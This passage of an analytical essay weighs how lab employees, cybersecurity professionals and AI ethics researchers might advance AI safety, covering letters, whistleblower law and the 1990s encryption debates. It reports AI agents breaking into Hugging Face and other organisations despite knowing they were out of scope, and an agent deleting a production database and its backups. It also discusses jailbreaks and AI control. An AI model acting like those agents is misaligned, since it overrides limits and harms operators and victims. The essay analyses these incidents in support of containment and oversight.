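These shares are rough, since LinkedIn's totals presumably include lawyers and salespeople, and the share of researchers who signed may be a good deal higher. Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' employees but half of their signatures. It may employ more people who worry about AI, since some of its founders left OpenAI over safety. But its employees could also sign knowing that their chief executive agreed with them, and the count can't distinguish between the two explanations.

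### Why people who disagreed could sign

Some headlines misdescribed the request. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately described a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

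The difference helps explain why so many people signed. According to Zvi, the drafters broadened support by asking for preparation instead of immediate action, writing of "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, and not spelling out the threat to human survival. Someone could therefore sign without believing that it was time to slow down or that AI might kill everyone.

The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

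Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the drafters had conceded too much to get this breadth. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if their joint statement opened by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because a reader may take it to mean today's security failures, while some signatories mean machines replacing humanity. Zvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and correct.

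The drafters were probably right to word a first request mildly. A blunter letter would have lost people like Sawyer, and the government could have dismissed it as the work of a faction. But the signatories have agreed only that the world should have a way to slow or stop AI development. If someone proposes actually doing so, Sawyer and Carroll may well disagree.

### What has happened since

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November OpenAI published figures showing how its models had improved over time on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It called on other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to help pace development, according to Zvi's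 *AI #196*. OpenAI also announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who examine its work from within. Amodei then wrote a second essay setting out what he wanted from legislation and what Anthropic had already done on its own, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

US Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a frontier AI bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

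It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The letter came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which would have drawn attention to the subject anyway. The new measures also fall well short of what the signatories requested. A published metric lets outsiders see how quickly models are improving, and an evaluator can report a danger, but neither can make competing companies slow down together.

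### When management disagrees

The letter is good evidence that many employees of these companies are worried and can coordinate across rival firms. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. An employee who had kept her worries to herself could now see that a thousand others shared them, and the others could see that she was worried too. That should make it easier for them to act together again.

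Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so it is not evidence that employees can overrule an unwilling employer. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained that it was the signatories' own company and that they "could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who could at least try to stop Anthropic, but not to an engineer who can only quit. Amodei would presumably answer that his competitors would carry on. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back.

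Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came closest to dissent when he signed on the same day that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Few of Zhao's colleagues seem to have signed at launch. The three companies in Trask's count account for 1,095 of the 1,134 signatures at that point, leaving about 40 for Meta and everyone else.

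Employees had much less support from management in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They all argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few who could hold the companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid employees from criticizing them over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism.

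One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already won a dispute of this kind. When he left OpenAI that year, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. His case shows that a single employee can embarrass a company into a concession, but this one concerned how OpenAI treated people who left, and it didn't require the company to change or delay any product.

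Employees who opposed military contracts in 2026 failed to persuade their employers to turn down the business. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter after the US government pressured Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* reports that both companies were then said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Both later signed deals with the Pentagon. Only Anthropic, whose management wanted the limits, kept them through the dispute.

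In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped force the board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive by threatening to leave. This showed that they can act together quickly when the company's future is at stake. But they were defending their boss, and it is easier to threaten to leave when the boss is leaving too. No comparable group of employees has yet tried to make a frontier company delay a model that its management wanted to release.

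### Equity and contracts

Most employees of these companies receive part of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares). Equity usually vests over several years, so an employee who resigns early gives up the unvested part. Kokotajlo risked losing even his vested equity, which he had already earned.

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal private information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals nothing private. A former employee bound only by the first could say she considers the company reckless but could not share private evidence, while someone bound by both could do neither.

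Equity can also make employees more independent. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Once employees can sell their shares, those who have become rich can afford to resign or go without work for a while. Recent hires have more to lose by leaving, and everyone who keeps shares has a reason to want the price to rise.

Even without a restrictive contract, employees may fear dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues don't claim to know why OpenAI dismissed her, but they argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove and that coworkers draw their own conclusions about the danger of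 objecting.

### What the law protects

The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, including those who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. US law generally protects private-sector employees only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports that someone has broken the law. An employee who believes a model is dangerous may have no violation to report, because many of the risks she fears are not illegal.

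California's SB 53 goes further, but Sayidali and colleagues consider its threshold too high. They say it protects safety warnings only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned in June 2026 only that the company's agents would break out of a test and into Hugging Face. She would have been right, but she might have struggled to show that she was warning of a catastrophe. To be sure of protection, she would have had to argue that something far worse could happen.

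The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and could report it to her company or the government. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. According to Grassley's office, 22 groups had written in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

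Neither route had succeeded by the autumn. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, so supporters have little time before they must start again.

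Employees in California could also lose whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would, according to her office, have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau and colleagues report that her reworked version would override only state laws that are less strict. That would be safer for whistleblowers, although much would depend on how the courts decided which law was stricter.

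### Resignations

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN names his warning and AI leaders' calls for a slowdown as sources of pressure on lawmakers. In November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, he pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to accuse him of seeking publicity for money.

Other departures have had different causes. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and then warned about the technology he had helped build. The Google director who resigned in June 2026 objected to military contracts, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI to build AI themselves. Advocates should not count these people together as if they had all left over the same danger.

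None of these resignations is known to have stopped a model. Anthropic had released another one, Claude Fable 5.2, by the time Coxon made his pledge. A company with thousands of employees can manage without one researcher. The resignations brought publicity, but a person can resign from a company only once. She then loses access to new information, so her warnings become less relevant as newer models replace the ones she worked on.

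### Join, stay or leave

Amodei gives the best argument for joining a frontier AI company. He reasons that several companies can build powerful AI, so how they build it matters enormously, and a responsible company can push the others to improve. He calls this a "race to the top" and says hiring contributes to it. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

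This mechanism is plausible because the companies compete for the same scarce people, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi suspects that some candidates cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what recruits want. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which makes its competitors hurry. If he is right that even the most careful company's standards are inadequate, its good example does not make up for the faster race.

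People already working at these companies have a further reason to stay. They can test a model before its release, object while managers can still change it, and notice if the company quietly drops a promise. If everyone who worries about AI resigned, those who remained would be less likely to object. This argument is strongest for people who test models or investigate failures, and weakest for those whose main task is to make models more capable. It also depends on whether managers listen, because an employee who has objected several times without effect is mostly helping the company do what she objected to.

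The best case for leaving, or never joining, is that every skilled employee speeds up development and that the job gradually changes the people who take it. They will have colleagues they like, shares that rise with the company's success, and a contract that limits what they can say. They may keep postponing their resignation because the next model always seems more important than the last. Outside the company, they could do safety research or advise a government without asking anyone's permission.

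Much of the dispute over whether people worried about AI safety should join frontier companies is about how easily they could be replaced. People often justify joining by saying that someone else would do the work anyway. If so, they do little harm by joining, but they also have little influence, because the company would hardly notice if they resigned. Employees who are very hard to replace have real influence, but they also do more to accelerate development. The argument for joining is strongest for jobs where the employee's concern matters more than their technical skill, such as deciding whether a worrying test result is serious enough to delay a release. A worried person needs a much stronger reason to accept a role that mainly improves capabilities.

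Anyone who does join could decide beforehand what would make them leave, and tell a friend outside the company. A limit they set before they have colleagues and shares to lose is more likely to reflect their own judgement.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics suspect that companies use warnings to protect themselves from competition. OpenAI may be able to afford to comply with rules about frontier AI that would ruin a smaller rival, and limits on the pace of development could preserve the leaders' advantage. The Next Web notes that critics make this charge after every safety letter from the big laboratories, but that nobody has proved the motive. A warning about dangerous abilities can also serve as an advertisement, because customers and investors learn from it how powerful the product is.

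The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is vulnerable to this criticism. OpenAI helped to word it, two companies endorsed it, and it committed none of them to do anything. But pacing the frontier would restrict the leading companies first. The criticism also fits some insiders much better than others. Amodei may gain from rules that suit Anthropic, whereas Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk, and the employees who opposed military contracts asked their companies to give up revenue.

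A company's warning can be true even if it serves the company's interests. A lawmaker who doubts the company's motives can ask for its test results and have independent experts examine them. She can also ask whether the company would support a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. Ordinary employees would be more convincing if they sometimes asked for measures that their employers opposed.

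### How the employees measure up

Employees of frontier AI companies understand current AI systems better than any other community, particularly unreleased models. That knowledge is spread unevenly, since a company's accountants may know little more about its models than its customers do. Knowing how to train models also doesn't make someone an expert on treaties or competition law, which a coordinated slowdown would involve.

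Concern is widespread among the companies' leaders but harder to measure among other employees. About 4% of the employees in Trask's count signed a moderate letter that two of the three companies had endorsed. The rest may have disagreed with it, been too busy or never seen it, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many are worried. In the UCL survey, researchers in companies were about as likely as academics to put existential risk first.

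Outsiders have good reason to listen to these employees and some reason to distrust them. They are most credible when they describe something they have seen and have nothing to gain from it, but that is also when their contracts restrict them most. They are less free to speak than academics and probably less free than most software engineers. They can safely repeat their employer's position, but they still risk their jobs, and sometimes their equity, when they contradict it.

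Employees of frontier AI companies potentially have more leverage than any other community, but they have rarely used it against management and have mostly failed when they did. Their leverage may not last. They have it because few other people can do their work, and "Pacing the Frontier" says that their companies could be close to automating that work. If that happens, a company will be able to continue without its researchers at the point when they most want it to stop.

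## Cybersecurity professionals

Cybersecurity professionals protect computers, networks and data from theft, spying and sabotage. Some run a company's defences, some investigate intrusions, and others break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, estimates the global workforce at 5.5 million in *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024). ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic* (2024) reports that this estimate is based on a survey of 15,852 practitioners and decision-makers, and that the workforce grew by only 0.1% in a year.

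Even if the estimate is far too high, the profession is far larger than the field of AI safety. If one in a thousand security professionals took up the subject, they would outnumber the staff of AI safety organisations by about five to one.

AI safety could also adopt the profession's custom for disclosing flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product normally tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Project Glasswing adapted this practice to AI in April 2026 by giving technology firms and government agencies access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities before these became public. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, called this "the right response" at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026).

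AI safety would benefit from similar rules for dangerous behaviour in models, which companies often discover long before outsiders do. But a company can't always fix a model the way it would fix ordinary software. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) warn that fixing one unsafe tendency may create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

### Accidents and attackers

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety, which deals with unintended harm, for example from a badly specified goal, from AI security, which deals with deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to detect accidental errors. But an attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum. To detect deliberate changes, the sender and receiver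 need a calculation that depends on a secret key.

According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), safety work protects the outside world from the system, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. The paper also explains why the two fields calculate risk differently. If a system fails by accident once in a million uses, ten million uses will produce about ten failures, but an attacker who discovers how to trigger the failure can cause it every time. Security specialists therefore plan for the worst case, even when the average failure rate is low.

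Security professionals bring the same habit to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Qi and colleagues argue that, from a security perspective, the broken restriction is itself the failure, even though critics sometimes dismiss jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice they extract is naive and impractical. A developer who learns to protect restrictions now will be better prepared when models are more dangerous.

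Cybersecurity professionals' habit of planning for the worst case suits advanced AI, because a system that searches for ways around its limits behaves more like an attacker than a random fault. Such a system also blurs the line between cybersecurity and AI safety. When an AI agent breaks into a company without anyone telling it to, the victim has suffered an intrusion and the developer has lost control of its system. Security specialists could contribute a good deal to AI control, a still very small field in which researchers plan for this possibility.

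*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that threat modelling, in which security specialists work out who might attack a system and how, is poorly suited to measuring the harm the system itself might do. It recommends using threat modelling within a broader safety assessment. For example, a security team might prevent thieves from copying a model without ever asking whether the model is safe to run. Preventing theft still matters for safety, since a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

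### Why the fields stayed apart

Funders helped keep the two fields separate. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe machine learning excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for that work through a different programme.

Most security staff also have more immediate problems. Their employers pay them to prevent breaches and fraud and to comply with regulations, and they carry those priorities over to AI. In a survey for *Chapter 1*, a report by the security vendor Darktrace, the most common concern about AI was exposure of sensitive data, at 61%. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another vendor's survey of 600 chief information security officers, who worried about their own liability. Officers who might be held responsible for a data leak have little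 time for risks that nobody at their company is assigned to handle.

Vendors have also taught the profession to distrust big claims about AI. Help Net Security's *Top product launches at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) lists one company that calls itself "the AI SOC that stops breaches no one else can". (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks.) Experience gives practitioners further reason for doubt. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), a survey of 536 practitioners by the training company SANS found that 63% saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 45%. Use of AI rose sharply over the same year without reducing this scepticism.

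Security professionals who have heard years of such advertising may think a warning about superintelligence is more of the same. Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian told an audience at BSides Las Vegas, a conference held alongside Black Hat, that anyone who says AI is more than mathematics "is trying to sell you something". He thinks companies should treat AI agents as disposable, like temporary servers.

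Security staff and AI safety researchers also learn about AI at different events, and the safety researchers have long relied on their own forums and invitation-only meetings. That separation is shrinking. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told security researchers in Las Vegas that the world might look "very, very different in a couple of years". But Geller (2026) found in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference* that people at Black Hat mostly wanted to know how AI would affect their own business or their part of the country's critical infrastructure.

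### One agent, two descriptions

At Black Hat, Ben Hanson of Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, described a recent accident in which the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted a company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. Hanson blamed controls that checked whether each step was permitted but did not evaluate the whole sequence.

A security officer would probably say that the agent had too much access. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that other security officers are trying to prevent this kind of unintended harm. She would ask who was responsible for the agent, why it could reach the backups and whether a person should have approved the deletion. She would then narrow its permissions and move the backups somewhere it couldn't reach. To her, the risk is lost data, angry customers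 and perhaps a lawsuit.

An AI safety researcher would start with the agent's behaviour, because it took an unwanted destructive action while carrying out a requested task. She would ask what in its training made this possible, whether testing could have revealed it, and whether a more capable agent might find a way around the new permissions. She fears a similar failure in a system that controls something no one can restore from a backup.

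The great advantage of the officer's repairs is that they limit the damage whatever caused the deletion, but they depend on the restrictions holding. An advocate could therefore ask her how she would contain an agent that was better than her own staff at finding weaknesses, which is a security question and so already part of her job.

Some security specialists already think much like AI control researchers. Emily Choi-Greene, who runs the company ClearlyAI, advised her audience at BSides to assume that someone will eventually manipulate the model, and to design the surrounding system to contain the failure. Control researchers also consider models that cause trouble without anyone manipulating them.

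### From the Clipper chip to "Keys Under Doormats"

Security researchers have influenced governments before. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own key, to be split between two government agencies. During a call, the chip transmitted data that let investigators with both halves recover the key to that conversation.

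The receiving chip was supposed to reject any call in which the sender had tampered with this block. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which would have caught almost any accidental error but had only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user with a computer and some time could generate random blocks until one passed. The call would then go through with strong encryption, but the block would be useless to investigators.

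Blaze's discovery alone didn't doom the chip, because a longer checksum would have made the trick much harder. Civil liberties groups opposed the chip, including Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had campaigned against "Star Wars". Technology companies feared that foreign customers would refuse to buy equipment that the US government could tap. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

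The argument returned when police and intelligence agencies again asked for access to encrypted data. Fifteen specialists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Diffie and Rivest had helped to invent modern cryptography. Eleven of the 15 had written a similar report in 1997, so the coalition was unusually stable.

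According to Conner-Simons (2015), the report examined whether governments could have access while keeping users' information secure. It mostly left aside the less practical question of whether police ought to have that access. It concluded that the access would also "open doors" to criminals and hostile states. The Internet Society quoted those words when it reported strong support from the internet's technical community. A passage in Statewatch's *SURVEILLANCE* shows that the specialists put the burden of proof on the other side by listing questions that policymakers should require answers to and asking for a concrete technical proposal.

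In October 2015 the Obama administration said it would not seek a law for the time being. The researchers deserve only part of the credit, because Apple and other large companies also resisted. The victory was not permanent either. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the UK government demanded access.

### What carries over to AI

The researchers were effective partly because they agreed with each other and kept to a question they were authorities on, as David Parnas had done with missile defence. They could also point to a specific flaw. Security specialists could take the same approach with AI companies by asking each one for a detailed account of how it would contain an agent that tried to escape, and then testing that account. Companies would find this harder to deflect than the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called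 for tools that nobody had yet designed.

But the encryption campaigners wanted to prevent a change, so delay was enough for them to win. Delay doesn't help someone who wants a frontier company to stop. The campaigners also had the technology industry on their side, whereas cybersecurity professionals who demanded restrictions on advanced AI would often be opposing companies that employ them or buy their services.

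The government could also tolerate losing because it could find other ways to get data, but a frontier company has no substitute for its next model. Neumann recalls in *Keys Under Doormats*, a shorter version of the 2015 report, that law enforcement agencies found new ways to obtain vastly more data after the 1990s, though they had warned that they would lose access to it.

Researchers can't examine most frontier models as closely as Blaze examined Clipper unless the developer lets them, so security researchers might have the most success demanding outside testing and incident disclosure. Both are familiar to the profession and would produce the evidence a more ambitious campaign would need.

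### After the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Days later, Anthropic said that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In August, Meta reported that its models had breached another company during a test run by a third party, according to *Η επίθεση στη Hugging Face σηματοδοτεί την έναρξη μιας επικίνδυνης εποχής κυβερνοεπιθέσεων*, an article on the Greek business site Insider.gr. Security professionals could immediately recognise these failures of control as intrusions.

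Anna Collard of the security training company KnowBe4 called the Hugging Face attack "a genuine shock to the system" in ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*. She was particularly struck by records showing that agents had recognised their actions were out of scope and continued anyway. Such behaviour is close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment. Richard Ford of Integrity360 drew a more practical lesson, that "a restriction only counts if it holds while an agent is actively probing it".

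Others wanted to move on, including Lior Div, who runs the security start-up 7AI. He told reporters that people should tone down the hype, since everyone already knew that AI could find vulnerabilities quickly. Executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) thought that businesses could no longer rely on an AI provider's built-in safeguards. According to the article, though, the incidents may not apply broadly to companies that don't test frontier models for hacking ability. Nearly all these people work for companies that sell security products or services, so their alarm may be partly salesmanship, as may their reassurance if they have a solution ready.

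Surveys taken after the intrusions show little sign that views have changed more widely. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) reports on a September survey of 209 security professionals by the publisher O'Reilly. Leaks through commercial AI tools were among the main concerns for 49% of respondents, and the same share named staff trusting unchecked AI output. The agents that worried them most were those with excessive permissions or no clear owner. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly said that fear of AI wiping out humanity distracts from harm happening today.

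Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* reports similar results from a survey of more than 300 security professionals that opened in July. Respondents most often worried about the data agents work from and the credentials agents use.

These surveys can't settle the question, because neither compared the same people's answers before and after July, and no published survey seems to have asked security staff about losing control of advanced AI. There is one sign of change within the profession's usual concerns. Ford notes that "excessive agency" (an agent having more access than its task requires) rose from sixth to third in a 2026 ranking of AI application risks by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. That could reflect the growing use of agents as much as the intrusions. Most likely, the incidents made containment seem more urgent to many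 professionals without persuading them that AI threatens humanity.

### The case for recruiting them

Security professionals understand how determined opponents defeat safeguards, and few others in computing do, but many know less about how AI models work. Only 7% of O'Reilly's respondents said they had no skills gap, although the question wasn't limited to AI safety. They would probably benefit more from a short course on how training shapes a model's behaviour than from another account of how attackers operate.

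Cybersecurity professionals are concerned about AI, but mostly about risks to their own organisations. An advocate could build on this concern by asking for containment that works against a capable AI agent, which would protect a company's data and also reduce the larger risk.

Security professionals' leverage depends on whether employers let them refuse a product. Zeltser found that the chief information security officer or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations surveyed. One in eight respondents said their organisation hadn't yet established who was accountable. Where security staff have authority, they can delay a purchase until the supplier provides evidence of testing. Government officials also listen to them. Senior US officials went to Black Hat to explain their plans for protecting the country from rogue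 or recklessly used AI models.

Through the encryption campaigns, cybersecurity professionals built a record of technical warnings that governments took seriously. Outsiders have reason to believe people whose job is to find faults, but less reason when they also sell the fix. University researchers and security staff at companies that don't sell security products would therefore be more convincing messengers than vendors.

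Freedom to speak varies just as much. An independent researcher can publish a flaw after warning the company, although testing a system without permission may break anti-hacking laws. A consultant who investigates a breach usually has to keep the client's secrets, and an employee who reveals her company's weaknesses may lose her job and help attackers. Rules requiring AI companies to disclose serious incidents would let these people discuss the evidence without leaking it.

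## Researchers in AI ethics and human-computer interaction

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) study how people use computers and how that use affects them, through experiments, interviews and workplace observation. AI ethics researchers study the present harms of AI. Both fields draw on social science as well as computer science. Many people in them were campaigning against technology companies before most AI safety advocates had any contact with legislators. They are potential allies with their own agenda rather than untapped recruits.

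### Facial recognition

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers named the companies, and a follow-up test in 2019 found that all three had released versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

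Campaigners then won restrictions on the technology itself. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. In June 2020 IBM left the general facial-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

The researchers share the credit with civil liberties groups, and the companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Other suppliers kept selling to the police. But the researchers had found a measurable fault in a product on sale and made its maker change it, which AI safety advocates have rarely managed to do.

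### Two fields that seldom meet

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. The split may be less sharp than these figures suggest, because they sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

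Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety researchers is rare in published papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how 3,536 papers dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as attempts to reject or discredit the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be among those 32. The researchers' check of these labels was imperfect because they changed some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons, but the disengaged majority is too large for this to matter much. The study did not cover newspapers or social media, where the dispute is more heated.

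### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Gebru made the same complaint in 2026, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina*. Critics fear that money, talent and political attention will go to a speculative disaster instead of to people whom biased systems already harm.

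The best evidence against this comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

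Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

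The experiments are good evidence against the claim that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. They are weaker evidence about money and politics, because a survey respondent can give every harm a high score, while a grant-maker has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

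There are signs that public institutions can stop prioritizing present harms. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. But it cited crime and national security as its reasons, so it is hard to blame the change on people who worry about extinction. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru now also objects to the national security framing because it can remove decisions about AI from public debate.

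Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. It also notes that OpenAI's restrictive staff agreements limited discussion of every kind of harm. A company that wanted to use extinction as a distraction would have had less reason to silence people who talked about it.

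A donor who gives to AI safety because she fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention rather than to research on bias. To show that AI ethics had lost money, critics would need to identify funders who moved it from AI ethics to AI safety. The claim about politicians' attention is more plausible, since a legislature has time for only a few AI bills a year, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

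The two concerns may also compete less than either side assumes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of today's systems can make other existential risks worse. A society flooded with false information, for example, might respond badly to a pandemic.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Ethics researchers also object to who the public treats as an expert. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the linguist Emily Bender criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", as reported in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. According to the article, interviewers greet the industry's warnings with awe and ignore its critics or label them sceptics.

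A related criticism is that the wealthy countries of the global North have decided for everyone which risk matters most. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that AI's immediate harms could be much more significant in the global South, and cites earlier misinformation campaigns in Kenya. It does not dismiss existential risk entirely, but questions ranking it first.

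The strongest reply is that extinction would kill people in Kenya as well as California, and nobody needs to share Silicon Valley's values to consider that a harm. A warning also isn't false just because the narrow group giving it dominates the discussion.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who doesn't consider extinction a credible risk, told NDTV in *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that calls for a slowdown are partly about "who gets to dictate who slows down". She expects a slowdown controlled by a few large companies to produce unequal access to AI. Even people who accept warnings about extinction should take her concern about control seriously, because people who understand how a model might escape control don't necessarily know who would be worse off if it were restricted.

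### Donors and their motives

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. TRT World's opinion article *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* attributes the letter to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority. It associates this view with billionaires and argues that it sacrifices people alive today. Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, also criticised the letter. The proposed pause therefore failed to unite critics of the largest AI companies, even though it would have constrained those companies.

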